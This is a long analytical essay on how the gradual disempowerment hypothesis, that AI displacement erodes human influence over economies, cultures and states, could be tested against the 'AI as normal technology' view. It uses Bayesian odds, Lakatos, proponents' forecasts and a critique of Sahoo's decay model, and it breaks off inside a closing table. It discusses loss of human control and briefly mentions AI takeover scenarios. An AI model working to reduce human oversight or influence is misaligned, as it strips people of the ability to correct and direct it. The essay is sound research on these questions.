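# What Would Count as Evidence Against Gradual Disempowerment

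## The hypothesis, its rival and what counts as evidence against it

Gradual disempowerment is a proposed way that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human influence over society without any machine seizing power. Firms, governments and audiences would replace people with AI one role at a time, for ordinary reasons like cost and speed, until economies, cultures and states no longer need people. This process is slow and nobody needs to intend it, whereas most writing on catastrophic AI risk deals with abrupt events, such as a system escaping its developers' control or a person using one to build a weapon. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that this replacement will, by default, lead to a lasting loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states.

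*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, set out the hypothesis in January 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version that July as a position paper, a category for papers that argue for a view. The main rival is the ordinary-technology hypothesis, that AI changes society much as earlier major technologies did, with people and institutions keeping control and setting the pace.

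People on both sides expect AI to destroy some jobs, enrich some companies and cause some scandals in government. A list of good or bad AI news therefore won't distinguish the two hypotheses. An observation could distinguish them by about 2036 if one side has reason to expect it and the other doesn't.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" broadly, for the degree to which any system, whether a computer program or an economy, satisfies what people want. Their argument then runs in six steps:

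1. Large societal systems such as markets and governments serve people fairly well at present, though nothing inherent in them guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them doing so. One is explicit action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit: the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
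4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively and widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest.
6. If misalignment grows, especially in several systems together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, perhaps to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive.

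The argument depends mostly on its second step. A person in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because growers, shippers and baristas want an income, and can pay for it because somebody wants that person's work too. No one designed the arrangement to look after coffee drinkers. On the same account, governments schooled their citizens and gave them political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. Culture has a cruder check, in that a set of beliefs that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear along with that community. This tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people is called implicit alignment. Much of explicit alignment depends on it too. For example, a strike works only where the employer cannot do without the strikers.

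Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen it absent. This also makes the claim harder to test.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Output climbs, crime falls and elections still take place, but people's choices matter less and less. For culture, the paper draws a parallel with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because the law has become too complex for a citizen to follow without a machine.

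Rising living standards are evidence against absolute disempowerment but almost no evidence against relative disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity in the relative case and warn that it could mask the shift.

### Which part of it could turn out false

The hypothesis combines a conditional claim, a set of mechanisms and a forecast, and evidence against one of these may not be evidence against the others.

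The conditional claim is that if AI replaces people across the economy, culture and government, human influence over those systems falls. Someone can accept this while doubting that AI will ever replace people that widely. A long stall in AI progress would not be evidence against the claim, because its condition would never have been met. A society that no longer needed its people's work and taxes but remained accountable to them would weaken it. AI has not yet produced such a society, so the evidence has to come from partial substitutes, especially states that live on oil revenue, an example Kulveit and colleagues use themselves.

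The mechanisms are the processes that would lead a society to gradual disempowerment. One is competition, because firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that hand decisions to AI, and states face the same pressure from other states. Another is that a government whose revenue comes from AI profits and whose police and army run on machines has less reason to keep citizens content and less to fear from them. The systems may also reinforce one another, as when companies that gain from replacing people spend part of the gain on lobbying and persuasion, which makes further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one system can weaken another. If the state supports people whom AI has put out of work, those people depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes.

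The mechanisms are the most testable part of the hypothesis, because they should already operate on a small scale wherever AI has replaced some people. They have also drawn the sharpest criticism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in the account increases risk. He says the account leaves little room for organised resistance or for differences between countries, and he cites the Hollywood writers' strike over AI and the contrast between European, Chinese and American regulation as signs that paths will diverge.

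The complaint is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that economic power would influence the policy and opinion that resistance relies on. Jedlička's historical cases also give mixed support. He cites the Luddites and the Swing rioters, who broke machines in early nineteenth-century England, but grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. Still, nobody has shown that the reinforcing loops are stronger than the opposing ones, and a decade of data could help with that. Protest would count against the reinforcement mechanism if it changed the terms on which AI is used and its gains survived competition from countries without such terms. Protest that only delays the use of AI fits both hypotheses.

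The forecast is that all of this will actually happen. It depends on the conditional, the mechanisms and a further premise, that AI becomes good and cheap enough to replace people almost everywhere. So it is the easiest part to weaken, and weakening it reveals the least about the rest. The forecast also describes only what happens "by default". Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, so strong laws that preserved human influence would not contradict them. To do that, someone would have to show that influence survived where nobody made much effort to protect it.

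In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) urge the same separation on people who worry about catastrophe, arguing that evidence for one step of a path to it does not automatically support the whole path. In their sketch of disempowerment, people transfer important authority to AI, then meaningful human agency erodes, then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Delegation alone doesn't establish the end point, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI and institutions that can revise the arrangement. To use invented numbers, if each of the three steps had a probability of 0.7 given the one before it, the whole path would have a probability of about 0.34. A study that made the first step certain would raise that to 0.49, a real increase but still far from proof.

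### The ordinary-technology position

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the rival view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat AI. They describe the prediction as their median outcome but do not give it a probability.

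Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. A better model doesn't affect an economy until someone turns it into a usable product and organisations rearrange their work around it. Electric motors didn't show up in productivity figures until nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because the large gains came only once factory owners had redesigned their buildings and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's big economic effects to take decades too, however fast the methods advance.

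Slow change is consistent with gradual disempowerment, though, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control matters more. They concede that requiring a person to approve every AI decision tends to lead either to rubber-stamping or to defeat by a less careful competitor, which are the outcomes Kulveit and colleagues fear. But Narayanan and Kapoor see many options between approving everything and trusting the AI completely, including audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs, tight limits on what a system can access, and designs that let people reverse its actions. They predict that as automation spreads, a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it did it.

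They expect markets to give companies most of the incentive to control AI, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they want regulation to cover cases where the harm falls on others. They find self-driving cars encouraging because Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Their discouraging example is social media, where people could not easily trace harm to a product and regulators moved slowly. If AI turns out mostly like cars, the competition mechanism is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires, but if it turns out mostly like social media, the ordinary-technology hypothesis loses one of its main supports.

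Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend the rival hypothesis, name mass job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, concentrated power, surveillance and democratic backsliding among the risks that normal AI may bring. They consider such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Because their view already allows for these events, the events don't count as evidence for gradual disempowerment over its rival. Partial losses of control don't distinguish the two hypotheses either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, control comes in degrees, one group can have it while another has lost it, and people have been losing some of it since long before advanced AI.

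*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) restates the position with a chart. It plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and a changed society. Technological determinists score high on transformation and low on bottlenecks, while people who want technology to fit existing professions and procedures do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want to score high on both. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, although in their first open-ended test of it, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They also regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform to keep serving its purpose. Their forecast is therefore conditional, much as "by default"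 makes the other one conditional, and both sides could say they had warned of it if institutions went unreformed and served people worse.

The ordinary-technology hypothesis is also hard to refute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a "very weak claim", almost a tautology to many readers, and say that a new breakthrough in capability should not make anyone more sceptical of it. They do predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But their original essay goes only as far as a world with advanced AI under human control, and they say they do not know what follows. Both hypotheses could therefore be true, at different dates. For the coming decade, they disagree about whether people are keeping control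 of AI systems as the technology spreads.

### Why one failed prediction settles little

Suppose a proponent of gradual disempowerment predicts that by 2034 most large insurers will let AI settle claims with no employee able to overturn the result, but in 2034 most insurers still employ people who overturn many of the AI's decisions. Competition may be weaker than the hypothesis requires. Alternatively, the models may still have been too unreliable, a regulator may have stepped in, or the prediction may have been ten years early. Because the proponent derived the prediction from the hypothesis together with several supporting assumptions, its failure shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

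The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment in physics never tests a single hypothesis on its own, only a group of them together. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to knowledge in general in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that a person can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, by making large enough changes to their other beliefs.

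Some such rescues are better than others. When astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, some of them kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They used this idea to work out where to look, and Neptune was found there in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

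Around 1970, Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, turned this kind of difference into a standard for judging research programmes. He described a research programme as having a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up and a belt of surrounding assumptions that they may adjust as often as they like. The programme is progressive if the adjustments yield new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

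His standard distinguishes defences of the hypothesis that make new predictions from those that don't. If people remain prosperous in 2036 despite heavy automation, a proponent might say that state support is hiding the loss. Combined with the argument about cures that weaken other systems, this yields a new, testable prediction that people should lose influence over government where they have come to live on such support. A proponent could also cite the closing pages of *Gradual Disempowerment*, where Kulveit and colleagues write that the process may cause kinds of harm that people cannot easily recognise in advance. That may well be true, but it predicts nothing when used to explain missing evidence, and a proponent who often relied on it would have a degenerating programme. Similarly, the rival's claim that "diffusion takes decades" can excuse any result unless someone specifies which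 bottleneck will hold and for how long.

### How much an observation should move belief

Lakatos judged programmes over long stretches of time. For a single observation there is a more exact tool, Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds on the hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The rule is then:

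new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives the gradual disempowerment hypothesis a probability of 0.30 and the ordinary-technology hypothesis the remaining 0.70. The old odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.429.

Now suppose AI companies become much richer and lobby much harder. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this, so we can assign it a probability of 0.9 under their hypothesis. But large new industries usually get rich and lobby, so we can assign it 0.8 under the rival. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which makes the new odds about 0.482. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, which is 0.482 / 1.482, or about 0.325. This development therefore raises the probability of the hypothesis by less than three percentage points, even though it looks like a textbook confirmation.

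Suppose instead that AI takes over a large share of paid work in several countries and their governments keep following public opinion as closely as before. Say this has a probability of 0.2 under the hypothesis and 0.7 under the rival. The likelihood ratio is about 0.286, so the odds fall to about 0.122 and the probability to about 0.11. An observation like this, which is less probable under the hypothesis than under its rival, is called disconfirming. Offsetting it would take about eleven independent observations of the lobbying kind.

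All four probabilities are invented, and most of the disagreement between real people will be about what they should be. Whatever the values, if one result would lower belief, the opposite result must raise it. If governments in those countries stopped following public opinion, the probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.3, and belief would rise from 0.30 to about 0.53. A proponent who would treat the good result as neutral cannot consistently treat the bad one as support.

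We can use the same calculation to measure the effect of protecting the hypothesis against unfavourable evidence. Suppose the proponent says beforehand that governments may well stay responsive for a while out of habit, and so raises the probability of the good result under the hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.6. If the good result arrives, belief in the hypothesis now falls only to about 0.27. But if the bad result arrives, belief rises only to about 0.36, instead of 0.53. Hedging in advance is legitimate, but it removes most of the support the hypothesis could have gained from the bad result.

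Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the observations are independent given each hypothesis. Many AI indicators aren't, because one recession could move wages, hiring and tax revenue together. Turning odds into a probability also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true, but both could be false. A small group of people might use AI to take power, or countries might follow different paths, as Jedlička expects. Evidence against gradual disempowerment may then be evidence for one of those outcomes and give no reassurance.

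### What ten years cannot show

No test that ends in 2036 can show that a loss of influence is permanent, and permanence is part of the claimed catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss effectively irreversible, which is what makes it an existential catastrophe and not just a bad period. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and realistic means of getting it back.

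Nobody can tell from ten years of data whether a loss of influence is permanent. Suppose the citizens of two countries have lost most of their influence by 2036, and those in one country win it back in 2050 while those in the other never do. The two countries' statistics could be identical in 2036. Similarly, people could keep their influence for one decade and lose it in the next, particularly if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Waiting longer does not help much, because if the hypothesis is true, nobody will be able to act on the confirming evidence by the time it arrives.

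Within a decade, researchers can still test the mechanisms and the early stages, and they can test reversibility in small cases. If decisions that people hand to machines become harder to take back, failed attempts to take them back should accumulate, and successful ones should become rarer as dependence deepens. Researchers can count both, but the successes are hard to interpret. A government that switches off a faulty system today still needs clerks, taxpayers and voters, and a proponent can fairly answer that the hypothesis is about what happens once it doesn't. A reversal is therefore stronger evidence against the hypothesis the more dispensable the people who forced it had already become.

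## What the proponents have predicted and what they say would be evidence

Checking the mechanisms requires knowing what they should produce and by when. The most useful statement is a resolvable prediction, which names a measure, a threshold, a date and a data source, so that strangers would agree on whether it came true. For example, "Official statistics for 2032 will put labour's share of United States national income below 50%" is resolvable, whether or not it is likely. It also helps if proponents say in advance which result would change their minds, because that makes the result harder to explain away.

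Proponents of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis have suggested many things to measure, and at least two have published probabilities. But they haven't forecast the results of those measurements, and the published probabilities are about the end of the process, not the stages that should be visible by 2036.

### The metrics in the 2025 paper

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measures for the economy, culture and politics. In addition to labour's share of income, Kulveit and colleagues want to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems become. Their proposed measures for politics include the complexity of legislation (a rough guide to whether a citizen can follow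 it), the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

These are sensible things to count, but none has a threshold. If AI systems made 40% of major corporate decisions in 2036, a proponent could read that as lost influence, while Narayanan and Kapoor could read it as managers using better tools. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell helpful augmentation of people from displacement of their influence, and most of the disagreement between the two hypotheses is about that distinction.

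A short online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, addresses this gap. It points out that if AI wrote everybody's code, people would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would be pleased. Figures on AI adoption therefore need to be supplemented with other evidence, such as interviews with users. The post also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, planting bad cases to see whether human reviewers catch them, and checking whether people can still predict how a system will behave. It illustrates the last idea with an artist, who has power over a piece if they can realise a particular vision for it. Someone who makes art by prompting a current AI system is mostly choosing among the results.

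Asking people how they feel is probably the weakest of these, because people could be relatively disempowered and still feel comfortable. Predictability looks better to measure because the result could count for or against the hypothesis. If the staff of an office that uses AI heavily can anticipate and correct its systems as well in 2036 as in 2026, the office's use of AI has grown without the loss that the hypothesis describes.

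Kulveit and colleagues also concede a lack of "external reference points". A doctor can compare a sick patient with healthy people, but nobody has a second human civilisation, without AI, to compare with this one. They add that the harm may be hard to recognise in advance. Readers therefore have a list of indicators with no thresholds, and a warning that the harm may not show up in any of them. The paper is honest about this difficulty, but as it stands, nobody can check whether its predictions are right.

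The abstract and plain-language summary of the conference version make a claim firm enough to contradict, though they set no thresholds for the indicators. Kulveit and colleagues write there that decision-makers at all levels will "soon" face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will "eventually" lose their place to those who do not. "Soon" and "eventually" are too vague to test, but the claim about who wins is more useful because it covers every competitive setting. If many firms or agencies kept people in charge and still held their position after ten years against rivals that had reduced human involvement, that would count against the claim.

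### Two forecasts with numbers

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who did not co-write the paper, made a forecast before it appeared. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave a probability of about 50% to human extinction through what he calls industrial dehumanization, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. The term refers, roughly, to an economy that no longer needs people and stops supplying what they need.

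The probability in a forecast like this should fall as years pass without extinction. Suppose that 40 of Critch's 50 percentage points are spread evenly across the ten years from 2030 and the other ten come later. (He does not give this breakdown.) If people are still alive at the start of 2036, 24 of those points have been ruled out, and the probability of extinction by this route should drop to 26 / 76, or about 34%. By the start of 2040 it should be 10 / 60, or about 17%. Critch has therefore taken a real risk of being wrong, which most people writing on this subject have not.

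Still, human survival is a crude test. Survival to 2040 would be evidence only against a fast version of the most extreme form of absolute disempowerment, because people could survive with hardly any influence left. Nobody would be alive to confirm the forecast if it came true, and it has no intermediate stages that someone could check in 2030 or 2033.

The other number comes from David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper. In a podcast interview published in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70% to 80%. (Wiblin, who interviewed him, dates the recording to August 2025.) By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values has gone, even if people are still alive. Wiblin asked him to divide the figure between sudden and gradual loss of control, but he gave only the total.

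Wiblin then asked what the figure would be if Duvenaud thought a busy future full of competing non-human minds was a good one. Duvenaud said it would fall to perhaps 5% or 10%. His forecast of events was the same in both cases, so at least 60 percentage points of his original figure depend on a value judgement. Wage data and voter surveys will not change that part.

In the near term, Duvenaud expects services to become better and much cheaper, and he thinks politicians who use AI will seem to represent people better. He also thinks there may be a long period when people are "sort of disempowered" but nothing disempowers them further. A proponent who agrees with him therefore can't treat a pleasant decade as surprising.

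He also expects voters to fear for their jobs and politicians to promise that people will stay in charge. He thinks these promises will fail because governments under competitive pressure have no workable way to keep them, and that voters will be frustrated election after election. To be testable, this prediction needs only a date and a rule for deciding what counts as a kept promise. It would count against his view if a few countries voted for human control of important decisions, wrote it into law and still had it in practice a decade later.

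In the interview, he also gives two conditions under which he would worry less. The first is that people remain indispensable in some important roles, in which case he says a government run by machines would not scare him much. The second is that someone finds a technical way to give everyone openly available AI models that serve their users but refuse to help with terrorism or violent seizures of power, which would substantially lower his probability. Few proponents have been so specific about what would change their minds. But the second condition depends on an invention that may never be made, and the first can't be checked without a list of the roles.

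Duvenaud thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely go some distance before a coup or a more conventional AI takeover removes the remaining human influence. In that case, nobody would see whether the gradual process could have done this by itself.

### The planned index

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that some of his colleagues were trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. He named Kulveit and another co-author, Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, and said he was not doing much of the work himself. The index is meant to turn the hypothesis into concrete questions so that experts and experienced forecasters can assign probabilities to the answers. He said that, for now, anyone who disagrees has to write their own paper or go on a podcast.

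As of October 2026, Kulveit and colleagues' website for the paper listed its chapters and its two published versions, but no index. Metaculus hosts related sets of questions, but an index would also need a way to combine them.

Duvenaud calls the present claims "very vague". He says that to make them precise, somebody must define what it means for a group of people to want something, and then work out what would have happened if they had wanted something else. He suggested a large fall in sexually transmitted infections as an indicator, since it might mean that people had retreated into isolated virtual lives. But as he points out, the indicator is no use by itself, because the fall could also mean that public health had made a breakthrough, or that the virtual lives were wonderful.

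Duvenaud had similar trouble with an example from culture. When OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had become attached to it objected so strongly that the company relented. Duvenaud first called this a very good example of cultural disempowerment. Wiblin said he didn't see how it was one, and Duvenaud agreed that it wasn't disempowerment in itself, since people had wanted more GPT-4o and got it. He was worried about where such attachments could lead once people make fewer of the decisions. If Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, can reclassify a case within a few minutes of conversation, two people classifying a hundred cases independently are unlikely to agree on them.

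A good measure might also become unreliable over time. Duvenaud considers using a threshold, whether more than 10% of output goes to human beings. He then objects that if large sums depended on who counted as human, mixtures of people and machines would fight to be included. The official human share could then stay above 10% while people in today's sense received almost none of it.

He worries most that disempowerment may be invisible until it is complete. He compares people to a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each meal looks like evidence of the farmer's goodwill, but a farmer fattening the bird would feed it just the same, so the meals have a likelihood ratio of 1. If the comparison holds, good years can never count against the hypothesis. But the turkey could still look at what happens on other farms, or at what farmers do with birds that stop gaining weight. Studying oil states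 and heavily automated offices is roughly the human equivalent.

Duvenaud is working on a different tool. With Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, and a few others, he is training language models only on text from before a cut-off such as 1930. They can then have a model predict the newspaper headlines of 1940, score its answers against the real ones and improve the method. Later they would use the method to predict 2035 with a model trained on text up to 2025. If it worked, people could ask what a particular policy would lead to, which matters more here than a bare forecast.

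Much of the effort so far has gone into keeping later knowledge out of the old text. Even the choice of question can give away the answer. Most people who ask about a war between two countries ask because something happened between them, so a model tested on such questions learns to expect events. Duvenaud gives the example of a visitor from the future who asks whether Lithuania will invade Canada, where the question itself would give you a reason to worry. An index of disempowerment would face a related difficulty, since its questions would come from people who are already worried.

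### Douglas's research list

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, another of the paper's authors, published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of projects for other people to do. In the section on indicators, he asks which features of the world are relevant, how to measure and forecast them, how to combine them into a representative set, and how to allow for important things that nobody can measure. He adds that governments may be poor customers for the results, because some may want their citizens to have less influence. He says this is the project on the list he most wishes he could do himself, but that he is making no effort to do it.

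He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours, and promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received. According to a later note, he had received seven. That is a small response to a claim about the permanent loss of humanity's future, but it may reflect how few people work on the subject more than the subject's merits.

One question on the list comes very close to what a test requires. Douglas asks how the world would need to look in three years, around 2028, for people to feel that things were going well. An answer would have specified a result and a date, but he doesn't give one.

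Douglas also collects the main objections to the paper, and several of them could become predictions. One is that total wealth may grow faster than people's share of it shrinks. Another is that ordinary people might keep pace with AI by owning a slice of everything, as they can with an index fund. A third is that AI may help citizens coordinate more than it helps governments oppress them. Douglas wants someone to work out the best version of each objection and the extra assumptions it needs. The wealth objection, if true, would answer only the concern about absolute disempowerment. Evidence that citizens were using AI to win disputes with their governments would go further, because it bears on influence itself.

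Two of his other remarks make the hypothesis harder to refute. He expects rules against disempowerment to be crucial in the short term and "basically doomed" in the long term, so he would not be very surprised if such rules were still working in 2036. He also thinks readers are wrong to reduce the paper to a claim about competition, because technology can make people harm themselves without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as some drugs do. He may well be right, but if so, showing that competition is weaker than the paper suggests would remove only part of the case, and he does not say how large a part.

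### Old trend or new break

Proponents also disagree about when the process starts. Duvenaud's account suggests a fairly distinct starting point, when states stop needing their people. He thinks people have never had much control over their governments, so most of their protection has come from implicit alignment, in which states serve people because they need them. The comparison with oil states and the related idea of an "intelligence curse" also assume that people are in danger once states no longer need them.

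Other proponents see AI as a stronger version of technologies that process information and model people's behaviour, which have been helping to turn money into influence for some time. Algorithmic trading and targeted marketing would be early examples. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that the shift away from serving people happened before AI arrived.

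The two versions predict different data. If the process is a continuation, measures of human influence should already be falling, and should fall faster where AI spreads. If it needs a break, they could stay flat or even improve until AI has made most people dispensable, which may not happen by 2036. (The division is not a clean one. Duvenaud also says the process is already happening in a few small ways.)

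Suppose that by 2036 AI has replaced only a modest share of workers and governments are as responsive to citizens as they are now. Suppose also, again using invented numbers, that the probability of this result is 0.3 under the continuation version, 0.8 under the break version and 0.8 under the ordinary-technology hypothesis. Someone who had given the continuation version a probability of 0.30 against the ordinary-technology hypothesis should drop to about 0.14, while someone who had given the break version 0.30 should not move. Someone who meant "gradual disempowerment" loosely and split the 0.30 evenly between the two versions would drop only to about 0.23, because the result is evidence against only one of them.

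The continuation version is easier to test soon. But if influence was already declining before AI, we would expect it to keep declining even without AI. Defenders of this version need to show that the decline became steeper and that AI caused the change.

Critics also argue that if control means that things happen when most people want them, people already lack it. In a liberal democracy, a majority of citizens who wanted a particular company to shut down a data centre could not reliably make that happen, because laws and procedures protect the company. Defenders answer that a large enough majority that cared enough could get a law passed, and that cases where it fails often reflect unequal power among people more than any loss of control by people as a whole. Neither side suggests a measure, but one could track how large a majority has to be, and how long it has to wait, before it gets its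 way. Both numbers should grow if AI is eroding control.

### A model with rates of decay

One recent paper, Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), does put numbers on the process. It describes governments that rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In its account, AI systems that select information for the attention it attracts worsen policy myopia, the habit of favouring visible crises over slow, hidden risks. Governments then spend on emergencies, and their long-range experts leave or get reassigned. With fewer people able to judge the AI's recommendations, governments delegate more to it, which further reduces their ability to judge them.

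Sahoo writes C for an institution's capacity to contest and change what the AI recommends, and D for the share of decisions it delegates, from 0 to 1. Each year:

next year's C = this year's C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

An institution that delegates everything and never exercises its own judgement therefore keeps 83% of its capacity each year. It loses half in under four years and has about 16% left after ten. Sahoo argues that below some threshold, rebuilding becomes too expensive for any institution to attempt. He estimates that an institution reaches this threshold in 15 to 20 years at these rates, in 40 or 50 years at slower rates of 3% and 2%, and in 8 to 12 years if both rates are 15%.

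The equation has no term for learning, hiring or reform. Every term after the 1 in the bracket is subtracted, so capacity can only stay level or fall, and any steady amount of delegation eventually takes it to zero. Sahoo reports that a full redesign of institutions would let capacity recover, but the equation as printed cannot produce a recovery. He assumes the decline, and the simulation shows only how fast capacity falls at the chosen rates.

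So a lot depends on the 8% and 9%, and their sources are poor. For the loss of skills through disuse, Sahoo cites a 2009 paper as showing that complex cognitive skills decline by 10% to 20% a month without practice. That paper, "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", is about how people hold words in mind for seconds, and it argues against decay over time. For the loss through delegation, he cites a 1989 book as tracking the privatisation of the UK Prison Service, but Britain's first modern privately run prison opened in 1992.

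Sahoo also gets the arithmetic wrong. He cites an experiment in which people who relied on AI lost 10% to 15% of their ability to correct it each month, and concludes that the yearly rate is about 10% to 15%. A monthly loss of that size compounds to between 72% and 86% a year. Elsewhere in the same appendix he converts monthly losses of 10% to 20% into yearly losses of 60% to 95%, which is about right, and then calls his 9% conservative by comparison. The large gap between 9% and those yearly losses suggests that the studies are measuring something other than what the model needs.

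As a historical check, Sahoo also calculates that United States federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The dollar amounts and percentages cannot both be right, because $150 billion would be 86% of a budget of about $174 billion, and the federal government spent around $2.7 trillion in 2007. Even correct figures would mostly cover years before governments used AI for much, so they would show at best that institutions can decay without AI.

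The list of indicators in Sahoo's appendix is more useful than the simulation. It includes how long policy experts stay in prevention work compared with crisis agencies, how well institutions coordinate without AI, and how often people challenge an AI's recommendations. He says which direction would be bad for each, so that a fall in challenges, for example, would mean that capacity was eroding. But a fall could also mean that the recommendations had improved, and he argues separately that formal complaint channels can make things worse by making decisions that never change look respectable. The share of challenges that succeed in cases where an independent check finds the AI wrong would be harder to explain in other ways.

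Sahoo's general claim can also be tested, whether or not his rates are right. Even at the slowest rates he tries, an institution that had delegated everything and stopped using its own judgement would have only about 60% of its capacity left after ten years. If agencies that delegated nearly everything in the late 2020s could still catch and overturn wrong decisions almost as well in the late 2030s, the model would be wrong at every rate he tries. The agencies might instead have kept practising, but then somebody would have learned how to prevent the decay.

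### Whether the claim is clear enough to test

Some informed readers doubt that gradual disempowerment is a definite claim. In the comments under Douglas's list, a critic who appears to be the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he could not form a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that both made sense to him and matched the paper, though he allowed that he might be missing something. This complaint is more serious than saying the hypothesis is false, because someone who cannot tell what a hypothesis implies cannot say what would refute it.

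Proponents usually reply that the field is young and has to build its measures first. Duvenaud calls clarifying the claims "the most basic groundwork". He describes his own analysis as an amateur job and hopes that historians, economists and sociologists will feel provoked into doing it better. In its profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours reports disagreement about how serious the risk is and also wants more people to work on clarifying it.

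An exchange at a 2025 conference that Duvenaud helped to organise suggests that this can work. One speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another answered with a game-theoretic model in which two rival powers both keep spending heavily on welfare. Duvenaud was delighted that anyone had taken a position clear enough to rebut. So far the dispute is between models rather than about data, but it suggests checking whether welfare spending holds up better when there are two great powers than when there are many.

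The reply seems fair. Plenty of good ideas began without a measure, and people can reasonably prepare for a danger they can't yet quantify. But proponents don't always accept that, until there is an agreed measure, a bad trend in wages or politics can't strongly support the hypothesis, for the same reason that a good trend can't be strong evidence against it.

Public discussion has begun before the measures are available. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* reported researchers' view that the time to prepare is now, and one of them called it "a civilization-scale problem". According to Duvenaud, David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, has gone to a large AI conference in a T-shirt reading "Just don't build AGI". These are views about what to do, and a person could hold them whether they put the probability of gradual disempowerment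 at 10% or 90%. The table relies on the joint paper for Krueger, Kulveit and the remaining co-author, Nora Ammann.

### Who has committed to what

The last column includes conditions that follow from a proponent's own numbers or claims, marked as implied.

| Who | Measure | Threshold | Date | Result that would change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Several each for the economy, culture and politics | None | "Soon" and "eventually" | None given with the metrics; implied: organisations that keep people in charge and go on competing successfully |
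| Critch | Human survival | Extinction | Mostly 2030 to 2040, at about 50% | Implied: survival past 2040 |
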